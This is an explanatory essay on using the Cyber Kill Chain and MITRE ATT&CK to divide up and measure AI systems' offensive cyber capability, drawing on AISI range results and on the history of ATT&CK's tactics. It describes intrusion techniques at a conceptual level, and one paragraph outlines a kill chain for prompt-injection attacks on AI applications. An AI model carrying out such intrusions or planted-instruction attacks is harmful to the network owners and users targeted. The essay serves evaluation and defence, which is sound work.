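# The Cyber Kill Chain, MITRE ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain as ways to divide up AI cyber capability

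## What an intrusion involves and what a capability taxonomy must do

The Cyber Kill Chain, MITRE ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain are frameworks for dividing a cyberattack into parts. Security teams use them to describe attacks, compare them and plan defences. People who evaluate AI systems have since used them to work out which parts of an attack an AI system could carry out.

The Cyber Kill Chain is the oldest of the three. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), at the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin, divided an attack into a sequence of phases in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* so that defenders could stop intruders early instead of cleaning up after them. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces ATT&CK to work at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, which released it in May 2015 after using it to get better at detecting intruders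 already inside a network. The Unified Kill Chain, which Microsoft dates to 2017, combines elements of both. Paul Pols designed it in his Leiden University master's thesis, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, for "analyzing, comparing and defending against cyber attacks".

### One intrusion, from first look to stolen data

An intrusion is an attack in which someone gains unauthorised access to a computer network and acts inside it. Some cyberattacks are not intrusions. For example, an attacker can make a website stop responding by flooding it with traffic, without gaining access to its network.

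*Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a fairly modest real case that contains most of the parts of an intrusion. The attackers wanted to get into a high-profile British organisation. They picked one of its system administrators, the staff who run its computers, and learned what interested that person, probably from public sources. This preparatory research is called reconnaissance.

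They then wrote an email based on those interests and sent it to the administrator's personal address. Deceiving people by message is called phishing, or spear-phishing when the attacker writes the message for one recipient. The administrator read the email on a work computer and downloaded a document containing malware, which is software that acts against the interests of the machine's owner. The malware needed permission to run, and it kept prompting the administrator until they clicked "OK".

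The attackers now had a foothold, the first working access to a machine inside the target network. Much of the field's vocabulary is defined relative to that moment, including "pre-compromise" for everything before it and "post-compromise" for everything after.

They could have got their foothold another way. The NCSC defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an IT system that an attacker can use, and lists software flaws, legitimate features open to misuse and human error as sources. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. If the software's maker does not yet know about the weakness, both the weakness and the exploit are called a "zero-day". Exploits are the most common way in, at 32% of cases, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the Google-owned security firm's investigations during 2025. SecurityWeek, reporting the same figures, gives phishing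 11%, an earlier compromise 10% and stolen credentials 9%. Credentials are whatever proves to a computer who someone is, usually a name and password, and an intruder who holds valid ones may need no exploit.

Back on the administrator's computer, the malware altered the system to make itself start again after a reboot, which security people call persistence. It also began to contact internet addresses that the attackers controlled. Attackers direct compromised machines through a channel called command and control, or C2. Hutchins and colleagues explain that the infected machine typically has to open this channel by connecting outwards. Once it is open, the intruder can work inside the network almost as if sitting at the keyboard.

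After some days the malware downloaded a remote access tool, which sent screenshots to the attackers for nearly a week. The screenshots contained information about the network and details of several systems that the business depended on. Taking data out of a network without permission is called exfiltration. Staff then noticed the transfers, blocked the addresses and unplugged the machine. They were not slow by current standards, since Mandiant puts the global median time between break-in and detection at 14 days for 2025, and at 122 days for espionage cases.

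The choice of an administrator mattered because accounts differ in privilege, meaning what they have permission to do. An ordinary account may be able to open its owner's files and little else, while an administrator's account can install software and change settings across many machines. Intruders who get into an ordinary account therefore often try to gain more privileges, which is called privilege escalation.

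Here the intruders never got beyond the first computer. Intruders often need to go further, because the computer on which someone opened a malicious attachment seldom holds the valuable data. Moving from one controlled computer to others in the same network is called lateral movement. In another NCSC case, attackers planted a script on a large company's website, which an outside provider hosted, and infected more than 300 of the company's computers when staff visited the site. The company's monitoring caught them while they were preparing for lateral movement by mapping the internal network and picking out high-value users.

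That mapping is reconnaissance again, now from inside the network. Intrusions often loop like this, and the NCSC notes that a persistent attacker may go through the same stages repeatedly. An intrusion may also involve more than one group, since some specialise in breaking in and pass the access on to others. The foothold can therefore mark a division of labour between criminals as well as a stage in a model. SecurityWeek reports that the median time between break-in and handover fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which Mandiant's researchers take as a sign of closer collaboration.

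### Puzzles, simulated networks and the case for dividing

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI system could do all this. Two test formats dominate the practical side.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a self-contained security puzzle. The evaluator hides a string of text, the flag, somewhere in a system that has a weakness, and the AI passes if it retrieves the string. One puzzle might require breaking badly made encryption, and another might require reverse engineering, which is working out what a program does without its source code. Marking is easy because evaluators only have to check for the string, and they can produce puzzles at many levels of difficulty.

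A cyber range is a simulated network in which a person or an AI system can safely attempt a multi-step attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones", a mock corporate network that takes 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The same model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges.

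Those two numbers measure different things, and neither can replace the other. In a CTF challenge, the system receives a defined problem and is told that a solution exists. A real intruder has to notice that a particular file is worth opening before skill at opening it is useful. AISI points out that even its expert puzzles test skills only in isolation, whereas an actual attack chains dozens of steps across many machines.

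Single-skill scores are also hard for defenders to act on. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), written at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model that scores highly on a reverse-engineering puzzle. An organisation can't tell from that score whether to buy technology that makes its programs harder to reverse-engineer or to rewrite its incident response plans, because nothing connects the skill to a stage of an attack or to what that stage costs an attacker today.

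A test of the whole attack has the opposite problem, because a failure doesn't by itself show which part of the attack the system can't do. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, since it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

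Counting steps helps somewhat. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. These averages are far more informative than pass/fail results would be. But a count only shows how far a model got, so if it stalls at step 16, we don't learn whether it could have done step 25.

The remedy is to start the system past the obstacle in a separate test. The test needs its own starting state, which is what the system receives at the start, and its own success condition, which is the observable result that counts as a pass. Designing it also requires deciding where one part of an intrusion ends and the next begins.

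### Five requirements

A capability taxonomy is a set of categories into which an evaluator sorts what an AI system can do, in order to test and report each one. Few evaluators create one from scratch. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends describing threats with existing frameworks such as the Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK. Five properties determine whether categories that suit a defender also suit measurement.

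The most basic requirement is coverage, meaning that every step of an intrusion has a place in the taxonomy. A taxonomy that began at the foothold would leave out the research on the administrator and the writing of the email. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that existing evaluations typically did not cover all phases of an attack systematically, with much of the attention going to the exploitation of vulnerabilities and little to reconnaissance, evasion and persistence. AISI acknowledges that its ranges also have gaps. They start with network access already granted, contain no active defenders, and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. A perfect score on them therefore does not show whether the model could have gained access or stayed unnoticed.

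A category is separable if an evaluator can test it alone. Lateral movement is reasonably separable, since the evaluator can give the system control of one machine and name another as the goal. "Staying hidden" is not separable, because the system must be doing something else that it needs to hide, and any test of concealment also tests that other activity.

Each category should also have unity, meaning that it covers one kind of ability. "Getting in" would be a bad category because it combines persuading a person to open an attachment with finding a flaw in software. If one system succeeds at 90% of the persuasion tasks and 10% of the software tasks, and another does the reverse, both score 50% on a test with equal numbers of each. A defender would want to prepare for them quite differently, with staff training and mail filters for the first and faster software updates for the second. The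 Frontier Model Forum lists social engineering, which means manipulating people into weakening security, separately from discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Unity conflicts with coverage, because the easiest way to give every step a place is to make the categories vague.

A taxonomy also needs even grain, meaning that its categories should be of roughly similar size. The NCSC's four-stage outline of an attack (survey, delivery, breach, affect) doesn't meet this requirement, because "delivery" can amount to sending one email, while "affect" includes exploring the network, expanding access, establishing a long-term presence and carrying out the attackers' goals. This isn't a problem in a paper that advises businesses on basic precautions, but it is for an evaluator, because a system that passed three of the four stages might have done only a small part of the work.

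The usual candidate for measuring a category's size is the time a skilled human would take to do the work in it. AISI estimates this time for every task in its suite of narrow cyber tests, and for over a third of them it timed actual experts. The measure is rough because AI systems struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily do others that people find hard. Two categories that take a human the same time may therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system.

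The last requirement is stability, so that scores stay comparable over the years. If evaluators changed a category's boundary between one year's test and the next, a higher score might reflect the new boundary rather than new ability. MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The updates help defenders because attackers change their methods, but anyone comparing scores over many years has to stick with one version or keep converting between versions.

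Tests can also become less useful even if the categories don't change. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways this happens. Contamination occurs when a model's training data included the test or its published solutions, so its score overstates its ability. Saturation occurs when models score so close to the maximum that their results no longer show which is better.

AISI's narrow suite was close to saturation by May 2026. Its longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt. It did so within AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. AISI uses this limit so that it can compare results from different years, but acknowledges that the resulting scores understate what current models can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot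 calculate the task length at which a model begins to fail. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and it expects that recent models would still improve with more.

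## The Lockheed Martin Cyber Kill Chain and its seven phases

Hutchins and colleagues at Lockheed Martin designed the Cyber Kill Chain to defend against "advanced persistent threats" (APTs), well-resourced and well-trained groups that run campaigns over several years to obtain sensitive economic, commercial or national security information. Most organisations at the time relied on antivirus software, patches (updates that repair known flaws) and cleaning up after a break-in. Hutchins and colleagues thought this inadequate against APTs because the clean-up came too late and was based on the idea that every break-in resulted from a fixable flaw, although APTs sometimes used zero-day exploits, which target flaws that have no patch yet.

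### The military original

The US Air Force already had a "kill chain", a sequence of six steps for striking a target: find something worth striking, fix its exact position, track it, target it by selecting a suitable weapon, engage (attack) it, and assess the effect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the sequence to a 1996 speech by Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, who predicted that early in the next century it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. The "engage" and "assess" steps were added later.

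The Air Force worried mostly about how long the steps took. In the 1991 Gulf War, American pilots struggled to destroy mobile missile launchers because the Iraqi crews could fire and drive off before anyone had located them. By 2003, when the same magazine published *Compressing the Kill Chain*, the Air Force wanted to strike such targets in under ten minutes and was trying to shorten each step and the handovers between them. Hutchins and colleagues explain that the process is called a "chain" because a deficiency at any step interrupts the whole process.

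Lockheed Martin's team took the Air Force's kill chain, a sequence of steps for completing an attack, and used it from the target's side to interrupt attacks. There was a precedent in work against improvised bombs, where analysts had modelled the bombers' whole operation, from funding to explosion, so they could intervene at each stage.

### Seven phases built around a payload

*Reconnaissance*, the first phase, is the research, identification and selection of targets. The paper's example is an attacker who searches conference proceedings and mailing lists for email addresses, social relationships and the technologies an organisation uses. This attacker has chosen a particular victim, as an APT does, rather than attacking whatever is exposed.

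In *weaponization*, the attacker combines an exploit with a remote access trojan, malware that looks harmless but gives an outsider control of a machine. Attackers typically use an automated tool for this, and the result is often an ordinary-looking PDF or Office document. In *delivery*, the attacker gets this weapon to the target. Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin's incident response team most often saw these groups use email attachments, websites and USB drives.

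*Exploitation* triggers the intruder's code on the victim's machine. The code usually exploits a software flaw, but the definition also covers tricking the user or using an operating system feature that runs code automatically. *Installation* puts a trojan or other backdoor (a hidden way back in) on the machine so that the intruder can keep access. *Command and control* opens a channel from the machine to the outside. According to the paper, APT malware in particular needs a person to operate it rather than running automatically.

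Only in the seventh phase, *actions on objectives*, can the intruder pursue the original goal. This is typically to exfiltrate data, though it could also be to alter data or put a system out of use. Alternatively, the intruder may want the first machine only as a way to reach others. The kill chain therefore includes lateral movement as one of several things an intruder might do in the last phase.

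Each phase uses what the previous one produced. An attacker has to build a payload before sending it, and the payload has to arrive before it can run and run before it can install anything. This makes the sequence easy to follow and ties the definitions closely to malware.

An earlier version of the kill chain had six stages in a looser order. Cloppert, who co-wrote the 2011 paper with two others, described it in *Security Intelligence*, a blog post for the security training organisation SANS. This version had no separate installation stage, put lateral movement under command and control, and ended with exfiltration. Cloppert wrote that some stages may run in parallel and that the earlier ones can swap order. For him, the important things were how far the attacker had got, how much damage that implied and what the defenders now had to investigate. In the 2011 paper, by contrast, the attacker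 must progress through every stage before reaching the objective.

### What the phases were for

The basic unit of the method is the indicator, which Hutchins and colleagues define as any piece of information that objectively describes an intrusion. An atomic indicator, such as an email address or a computer's numerical internet address, can't be broken down further without losing its meaning. A computed indicator comes from processing data. An example is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, which lets defenders recognise an identical copy. A behavioural indicator combines other indicators to describe an intruder's habits, such as first using a backdoor that sends a certain pattern of traffic to a certain address, then replacing it with a particular second program.

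Some indicators last longer than others. In an example published by SANS, Cloppert describes an attacker who forges the sender's address on an email and can easily change it. If the attacker sends the email through an open relay, a misconfigured server that forwards anyone's messages, finding another relay takes more effort than changing the address. Defenders therefore look for the indicators that the attacker would find hardest to change.

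Analysts use the phases to sort all this information. In a later post for SANS, Cloppert treats each phase as a set of indicators. How the attacker disguises the payload belongs to weaponization, how the payload reaches the victim belongs to delivery, and where the backdoor hides belongs to installation. This explains why weaponization is a separate phase, although it happens on the attacker's computers and the victim never sees it. The disguise arrives with the file, so analysts who take the file apart can recognise the same methods next time.

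The phases also form the rows of a planning table, the courses-of-action matrix. Its columns are six things a defender might do, which the authors took from US military doctrine on information operations. They filled it in with examples:

| Phase | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Web analytics | Firewall rules | – | – | – | – |
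| Weaponization | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention | – | – | – | – |
| Delivery | Vigilant user | Proxy filter | In-line antivirus | Queuing | – | – |
| Exploitation | Host intrusion detection | Patch | Data execution prevention | – | – | – |
| Installation | Host intrusion detection | "Chroot" jail | Antivirus | – | – | – |
| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Network intrusion prevention | Tarpit | DNS redirect | – |
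| Actions on objectives | Audit log | – | – | Quality of service | Honeypot | – |

In the exploitation row, monitoring software on the machine can detect an exploit, a patch denies it by removing the flaw, and data execution prevention disrupts it by blocking code from running in memory meant for data. In later rows, a tarpit degrades the attacker's channel by answering connections very slowly, and a honeypot deceives an intruder into wasting time on a decoy system.

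Van Impe (2018), writing for IBM, says ordinary defenders seldom use the last column, destroy, because it means acting offensively against the attacker, including by arrest, which is usually work for law enforcement. Van Impe also points out that the strongest response isn't always the best one. A company that blocks all mail from a suspicious domain never learns what the attachments would have done, and may miss the same attacker coming in from elsewhere. A team with the staff to analyse attachments might prefer to slow or deceive the sender.

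Twenty of the 42 cells are empty, and defenders are meant to read each one as a gap they might fill. The paper concentrates on stopping an attack before the last phase. For an intruder who has reached that phase, the bottom row lists ways to record, slow or mislead them, but nothing under "deny" or "disrupt".

### Working backwards from a late detection

Defenders often notice an intrusion late, perhaps when a machine starts contacting a strange address. They can then use the chain to work out what to look for. According to the paper, defenders who detect command and control can assume that all five earlier phases succeeded and that each left indicators. Analysts work back through installation and exploitation to the original email. If they can't establish how the payload arrived, they can't block the next one that arrives the same way. In the later SANS post, Cloppert says that less mature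 teams often get stuck somewhere between delivery and installation. He regards an inability to reconstruct intrusions as the defending organisation's failure.

Analysts can also work forwards through the phases when a defence stops an attack early. If a mail filter blocks a malicious attachment because it recognises the sender, Hutchins and colleagues want analysts to open the attachment and work out what would have happened next. It may contain an unfamiliar exploit or a new backdoor that the attacker will later send by another route. They call this analysis synthesis, and most organisations would skip it once the attachment was blocked.

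The Lockheed Martin paper illustrates the benefit of this approach with three attempts by a single attacker over seven months. In December the defenders detect the weaponization and block the delivery, then analyse the payload and find a zero-day exploit they have no defence against. In March the attacker uses the same exploit but changes the disguise and the delivery route, so the defences that worked in December no longer help. The attempt still fails, presumably because the defenders had prepared for the exploit by then. By June the defenders have detections and countermeasures at every phase from weaponization to command and control.

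All three attacks failed, so a count of outcomes would show no difference between them. Sorting them by phase shows that the defence was thin in December, nearly failed in March and had several layers by June. The measurement was meant to show which gap to spend money on next. It describes the defender's coverage and includes the attacker only as a test of that coverage.

### Three emails in March 2009

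The paper's real case follows the same pattern. On 3 March 2009, Lockheed Martin's team detected a suspicious email to five employees, all of whom had received similar emails before. The sender posed as someone at the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics and attached a PDF nomination form for the institute's technical committees. The PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had documented in February but did not patch until 10 March. It contained, in lightly encrypted form, a program to install a backdoor and a harmless PDF to show the reader. The harmless file was an exact copy of one on the institute's website, which revealed some of the attacker's reconnaissance.

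A second email came the next day, this time about a missile defence conference. The recipients, the attachment's name and the IP address it was sent from had changed, but the forged sender, the exploit, the encryption key and the installer were the same.

The third email, on 23 March, had a new sender, new recipients, an empty body and the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup". Its PowerPoint attachment exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft, which acknowledged it ten days later and issued a patch on 12 May. But the email came through the same internet address as the second, the encryption method was the same apart from a new key, and the installer and backdoor were unchanged. Lockheed Martin's team recognised the overlap and stopped the attack at delivery.

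It would be hard to rate this attacker's skill from the phase record. By the third attempt the attacker had an exploit for an unknown flaw, which can be among the hardest parts of an intrusion to produce. The exploit achieved nothing because the attacker had reused other elements, easier to produce, that the defenders already had on record. A company without those records might well have opened the same PowerPoint file and lost its data. The entry for actions on objectives is "N/A" in all three attempts, so the record contains no evidence of what the attacker could have done once inside.

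The case is only suggestive evidence for the method. It covers three attempts in one campaign, the team that devised the method chose it, and the paper does not report how many attacks succeeded.

### One mitigation and the whole chain

Hutchins and colleagues' central claim, drawn from cases like this, is that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". They also say that, contrary to conventional wisdom, such attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders. The first claim has become standard. *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2021), for example, repeats that preventing any stage prevents the attack.

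The claim is plausible for a single attempt by a single route, provided that the attacker needs every phase. Later critics dispute that condition. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), for example, calls the chain an idealised description that attackers don't always follow. Even where the condition holds, breaking the chain stops only that attempt, and the attacker can try again, as the attacker from the March emails did the next day.

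"Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense" argues that defenders can counter persistent attackers by making their attacks more expensive. Attackers reuse tools and infrastructure because new ones are expensive, so each failed attempt teaches defenders something about the next. Defenders who understand all seven phases of one intrusion can force the attacker to change all seven. This works as long as defenders add countermeasures faster than the attacker can change methods. The paper leaves modelling the attacker's costs to future research. These costs matter for AI because a system that could cheaply produce a new backdoor, disguise and mail route for every attempt would leave defenders far less repetition to exploit.

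### Malware, the perimeter and insiders

In *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, the best-known criticism of the model, Engel (2014) argued that the chain reinforces an outdated habit of guarding the network's perimeter against malware. He wrote that the first six steps all concern getting in and take relatively little time, while the seventh can last for months and contain thousands of small actions. He also objected that the model leaves out insiders, social engineering and remote access that involves no malware. He advised anyone who insisted on using the chain to concentrate on step seven, with software that detects unusual behaviour inside the network. His company, LightCyber, worked in that field.

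Parts of this criticism go too far. Lockheed Martin's team stopped the PowerPoint file at step three, partly by recognising traces of step two, although Engel says that defenders can't directly address steps one to three. The model also covers social engineering, since its definition of exploitation includes exploiting the users themselves. *Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs* (2022) reports a similar complaint, that the model gives insufficient support for phishing, even though the founding case study consists of three phishing emails.

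The complaint makes more sense for phishing that aims at a password. An intruder who logs in with stolen credentials has built no weapon, delivered no payload to the network and exploited no software there, and may not need to install anything, so three or four of the seven phases are empty. Engel is also right about proportion, because exploring the network, gaining privileges, moving between machines and stealing the data all fall into actions on objectives. That makes it as uneven a category as the "affect" stage in the NCSC's outline.

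The kill chain fits insider threats worst. Patrick Reidy, identified in Nextgov's *Insider Threats ≠ Hackers* (2013) as the FBI's former chief information security officer, told a security conference that the model was excellent for attacks but "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". Insiders already have legitimate access and break no technical rule by using it. In *Combating the Insider Threat at the FBI*, Reidy found that only about 5% of the people in 65 espionage cases had joined with bad intentions. His replacement chain therefore begins when a trusted employee turns disloyal or is recruited, and continues with searching for data, collecting it and taking it out. The most useful warning signs came from personnel records, such as who was facing discipline or dismissal, and Lockheed Martin's matrix has no row for such signs.

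Hutchins and colleagues present their model as one of espionage by outsiders. They did not promise to cover insiders, and they cite other people's phase models of insider crime as related work. Much of the criticism is about people treating a tool for one threat as a description of all cyberattacks. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain* still describes the model as a way to identify and prevent intrusions.

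Others have kept the idea of a kill chain but changed its phases. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) applies it to attacks on AI applications in which the attacker plants instructions in text the application will read. This chain also has seven stages, but it has separate stages for privilege escalation and lateral movement, and reconnaissance comes after initial access. The paper uses the chain much as Lockheed Martin did, to find where defences are missing. It finds plenty of work on stopping initial access and privilege escalation, three defences against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance.

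*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which advises AI companies on their own defences, chooses ATT&CK over the Kill Chain. It argues that the chain's sequence is too tidy and that its phases are so broad that they are hard to connect to concrete defensive measures. It notes that this difficulty was one reason MITRE created ATT&CK.

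## MITRE ATT&CK and its fifteen tactics

ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge) is a public catalogue of things attackers do to computer networks. MITRE compiles it mainly from published incident reports and threat intelligence. Strom and colleagues place it at a middle level of detail, between broad models such as the Cyber Kill Chain and databases of exploits and malware. Those databases cover exploits and malware in technical detail but contain little about when or why anyone would use them.

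### Goals, methods and records

A tactic is the attacker's short-term goal in taking an action. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of it. A procedure is the exact way a particular attacker carried out a technique.

ATT&CK places password theft under the tactic Credential Access. One technique under this tactic is OS Credential Dumping, or copying credentials out of the operating system. One of its sub-techniques is LSASS Memory, or reading credentials from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins. Strom and colleagues describe a procedure in which APT28, also known as Fancy Bear, used PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into that process and read the passwords. This one procedure involves three entries in the catalogue (PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory), so the number of techniques in an attack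 is not the number of steps the attacker took.

MITRE displays the catalogue as a matrix with one column per tactic. Tactics have no fixed order in time, even though the columns look like the phases of a kill chain. An attacker can skip a tactic or return to it. Strom and colleagues describe tactics as "tags". A technique has one tag for each kind of result an attacker can get from it.

The sub-technique Local Accounts, which covers the misuse of accounts that exist on a single machine, is a good example. According to MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020), attackers use such accounts for Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation or Defense Evasion. An intruder with the right password can get in with it, come back with it next week, or use it to do things that an ordinary user can't. (MITRE last modified this entry on 12 May 2026, two weeks after it had retired Defense Evasion as a tactic,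 and the description still named it.)

A technique can be tagged with several tactics, which makes it harder to give each tactic a single score. If an AI system is given a stolen password and logs in with it, that success could count under several tactics, and the evaluator can only choose between them by specifying what the login was for. Sub-techniques complicate scoring further because they don't always share all the tags of their parent technique. In the 2020 edition of ATT&CK, Process Injection had tags for both Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation, but its sub-technique Process Hollowing had only the Defense Evasion tag.

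The attacker's purpose can also decide which technique an action belongs to. Strom and colleagues give the example of deleting files, which they filed under Defense Evasion when the attacker does it to remove evidence. If the aim is to deprive the owner of the data, the same deletion is Data Destruction, under Impact.

### The Fort Meade Experiment

ATT&CK began as a shared list for exercises. In 2010 MITRE set up the Fort Meade Experiment (FMX), where researchers could test detection tools on a working part of MITRE's corporate network. They assumed that an attacker had already broken in, and they wanted to find that attacker faster. In periodic exercises, one team imitated known attacker groups while another searched the monitoring data for signs of the first team's activity.

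Strom and colleagues report that the main measure of success was "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" Answering that question required a list of documented behaviour. The team playing the attacker built its scenarios from actions on the list, and the defenders used the same list to track how much they could detect.

So from the start, ATT&CK was a tool for measuring defenders. MITRE's own staff performed the attacker's actions in the FMX exercise, so the exercise assumed that the attacker could carry out each one. An AI evaluator who borrows the list wants to know whether an AI can carry them out.

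ATT&CK's reliance on documented behaviour also limits its coverage, because a method that nobody has reported or published has no entry. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. MITRE partly compensates by accepting evidence from contributors who have seen attacks that were not made public, and from researchers who develop new methods that attackers are likely to adopt.

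### The fifteen tactics

MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the Enterprise matrix, which covers ordinary business networks and cloud services. MITRE keeps separate matrices for mobile devices and industrial control systems, each with 12 tactics. Fully describing an evaluation such as AISI's Cooling Tower, which leads from ordinary IT systems to industrial equipment, would require both the Enterprise and industrial control systems matrices.

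The goals in this table follow the definitions on MITRE's site, with an example of each:

| Tactic | ID | What the attacker is trying to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | TA0043 | Gather information for planning | Find out who works for the target |
| Resource Development | TA0042 | Obtain resources to support the operation | Write malware |
| Initial Access | TA0001 | Get into the network | Send a phishing email |
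| Execution | TA0002 | Run malicious code | Run a PowerShell script |
| Persistence | TA0003 | Keep the foothold | Schedule a program to run regularly |
| Privilege Escalation | TA0004 | Gain higher-level permissions | Inject code into a more privileged program |
| Stealth | TA0005 | Hide actions or make them look normal | Disguise malware as a legitimate file |
| Defense Impairment | TA0112 | Break security tools so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening | Switch off antivirus software |
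| Credential Access | TA0006 | Steal account names and passwords | Read passwords from memory |
| Discovery | TA0007 | Learn about the environment | Look up a machine's network settings |
| Lateral Movement | TA0008 | Move through the environment | Log in to another machine remotely |
| Collection | TA0009 | Gather data relevant to the goal | Copy files from a local disk |
| Command and Control | TA0011 | Communicate with compromised machines | Send commands through a developer tool's remote connection |
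| Exfiltration | TA0010 | Steal data | Transfer copied files out automatically |
| Impact | TA0040 | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data | Overwrite a disk so that the computer can't start |

The ID numbers do not follow the order of the columns, and they are not evenly spaced, because MITRE added tactics over eleven years.

### From nine tactics to fifteen

MITRE created the first version of ATT&CK in September 2013, for Windows networks only. The version released publicly in 2015 had 96 techniques under 9 tactics and covered what an intruder does after gaining a foothold.

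Collection was originally part of Exfiltration, because MITRE's staff saw stealing information as a single action. Strom and colleagues explain that they separated the two because an attacker may gather data well before sending it out, defenders can detect the gathering and the sending in different places, and how the attacker obtained the data matters as much as how it left. These reasons concern detection, but the split also suits capability testing, since finding the valuable files on a network takes different skills from getting them past a monitored boundary.

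MITRE also had an Initial Access tactic by the 2018 edition of Strom and colleagues' paper, and it added Impact in 2019. Until then, the tactics mostly described attackers who wanted to steal information, so ransomware, disk-wiping programs, and the manipulation of financial transactions fit poorly. MITRE restricted Impact to attacks on the integrity or availability of systems and data to keep it from becoming a catch-all. Impact includes floods of traffic that make a service unavailable, so ATT&CK also covers some attacks that are not intrusions.

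In 2017, MITRE published a separate model, PRE-ATT&CK, covering what attackers do before they gain a foothold. MITRE retired that model with version 8 of ATT&CK, which the *Archived Changelog* dates to 27 October 2020, and moved the content into two new Enterprise tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development. That brought the number of tactics to 14, where it stayed until April 2026.

In July 2020 MITRE also added sub-techniques, partly to bring techniques to a similar level of detail. Some techniques had become very broad while others described one narrow behaviour, and Strom and colleagues say this imbalance made the catalogue hard to display and understand. Any capability taxonomy faces this problem, and MITRE only partly solved it. Some techniques, such as intercepting two-factor authentication codes, had no natural subdivisions, so MITRE left them whole.

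The new level also makes long-run technique counts misleading. MITRE listed 219 Enterprise techniques in April 2018 and, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), 216 in October 2025. But by 2025 the catalogue also had 475 sub-techniques, up from none in 2018.

### Hiding from defences and breaking them

MITRE last changed the tactics in version 19, released on 28 April 2026, when it split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Its *Updates* (2026) for April describe the split as one of the release's biggest changes. Defense Evasion had been a very large category. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, counted 64 techniques under it across the Enterprise and Mobile matrices.

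MITRE divided the old tactic by the attacker's intent. In Stealth, the attacker tries to make malicious activity look normal. In Defense Impairment, the attacker tries to damage security tools so that defenders can no longer see what is happening or trust what they see.

D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains why defenders would want the distinction. D3 Security sells software for handling security alerts, so it has a commercial interest, but the reasoning is sound. A disguised program leaves the monitoring tools running, and analysts have to pick it out from thousands of ordinary events. If an attacker has switched off the monitoring, there may be no event to find, so defenders have to notice that an expected signal has stopped. They also need to respond differently, investigating further when they see signs of hiding but isolating the affected machine at once when a security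 tool has been disabled.

The split also gives AI evaluators more coherent categories. Disguising a program (Stealth) and disabling an antivirus tool (Defense Impairment) require different knowledge, but a single Defense Evasion score combined them. Defense Impairment is easier to test alone, because an evaluator can ask a system to stop a machine's logging and then check whether the logs stop. A test of Stealth must also include some other activity for the system to hide.

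MITRE has placed some techniques under both tactics, because an attacker may be breaking things while hiding. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of its security software, reports that a small number of others moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation instead.

The numbering adds to the problem. MITRE gave Stealth the old ID of Defense Evasion, TA0005, and created a new ID, TA0112, for Defense Impairment. It also retired the technique Impair Defenses (T1562), merging the main entry and two sub-techniques into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and giving the remaining sub-techniques new IDs. Most other techniques kept their IDs and only changed tactic.

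Elastic warns its users that this affects stored alerts, because each alert keeps the category that applied when it was created. A search for TA0005 can therefore return old alerts about Defense Evasion and new ones about Stealth under the same ID.

### What happens to an old score

Evaluation records have the same problem. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 gave an AI system 40 tasks under Defense Evasion, and it passed 24 of them, or 60%. In 2026 the evaluator sorts the same tasks into the new categories without running the system again. The result might look like this, with invented numbers:

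| Category | Tasks | Passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
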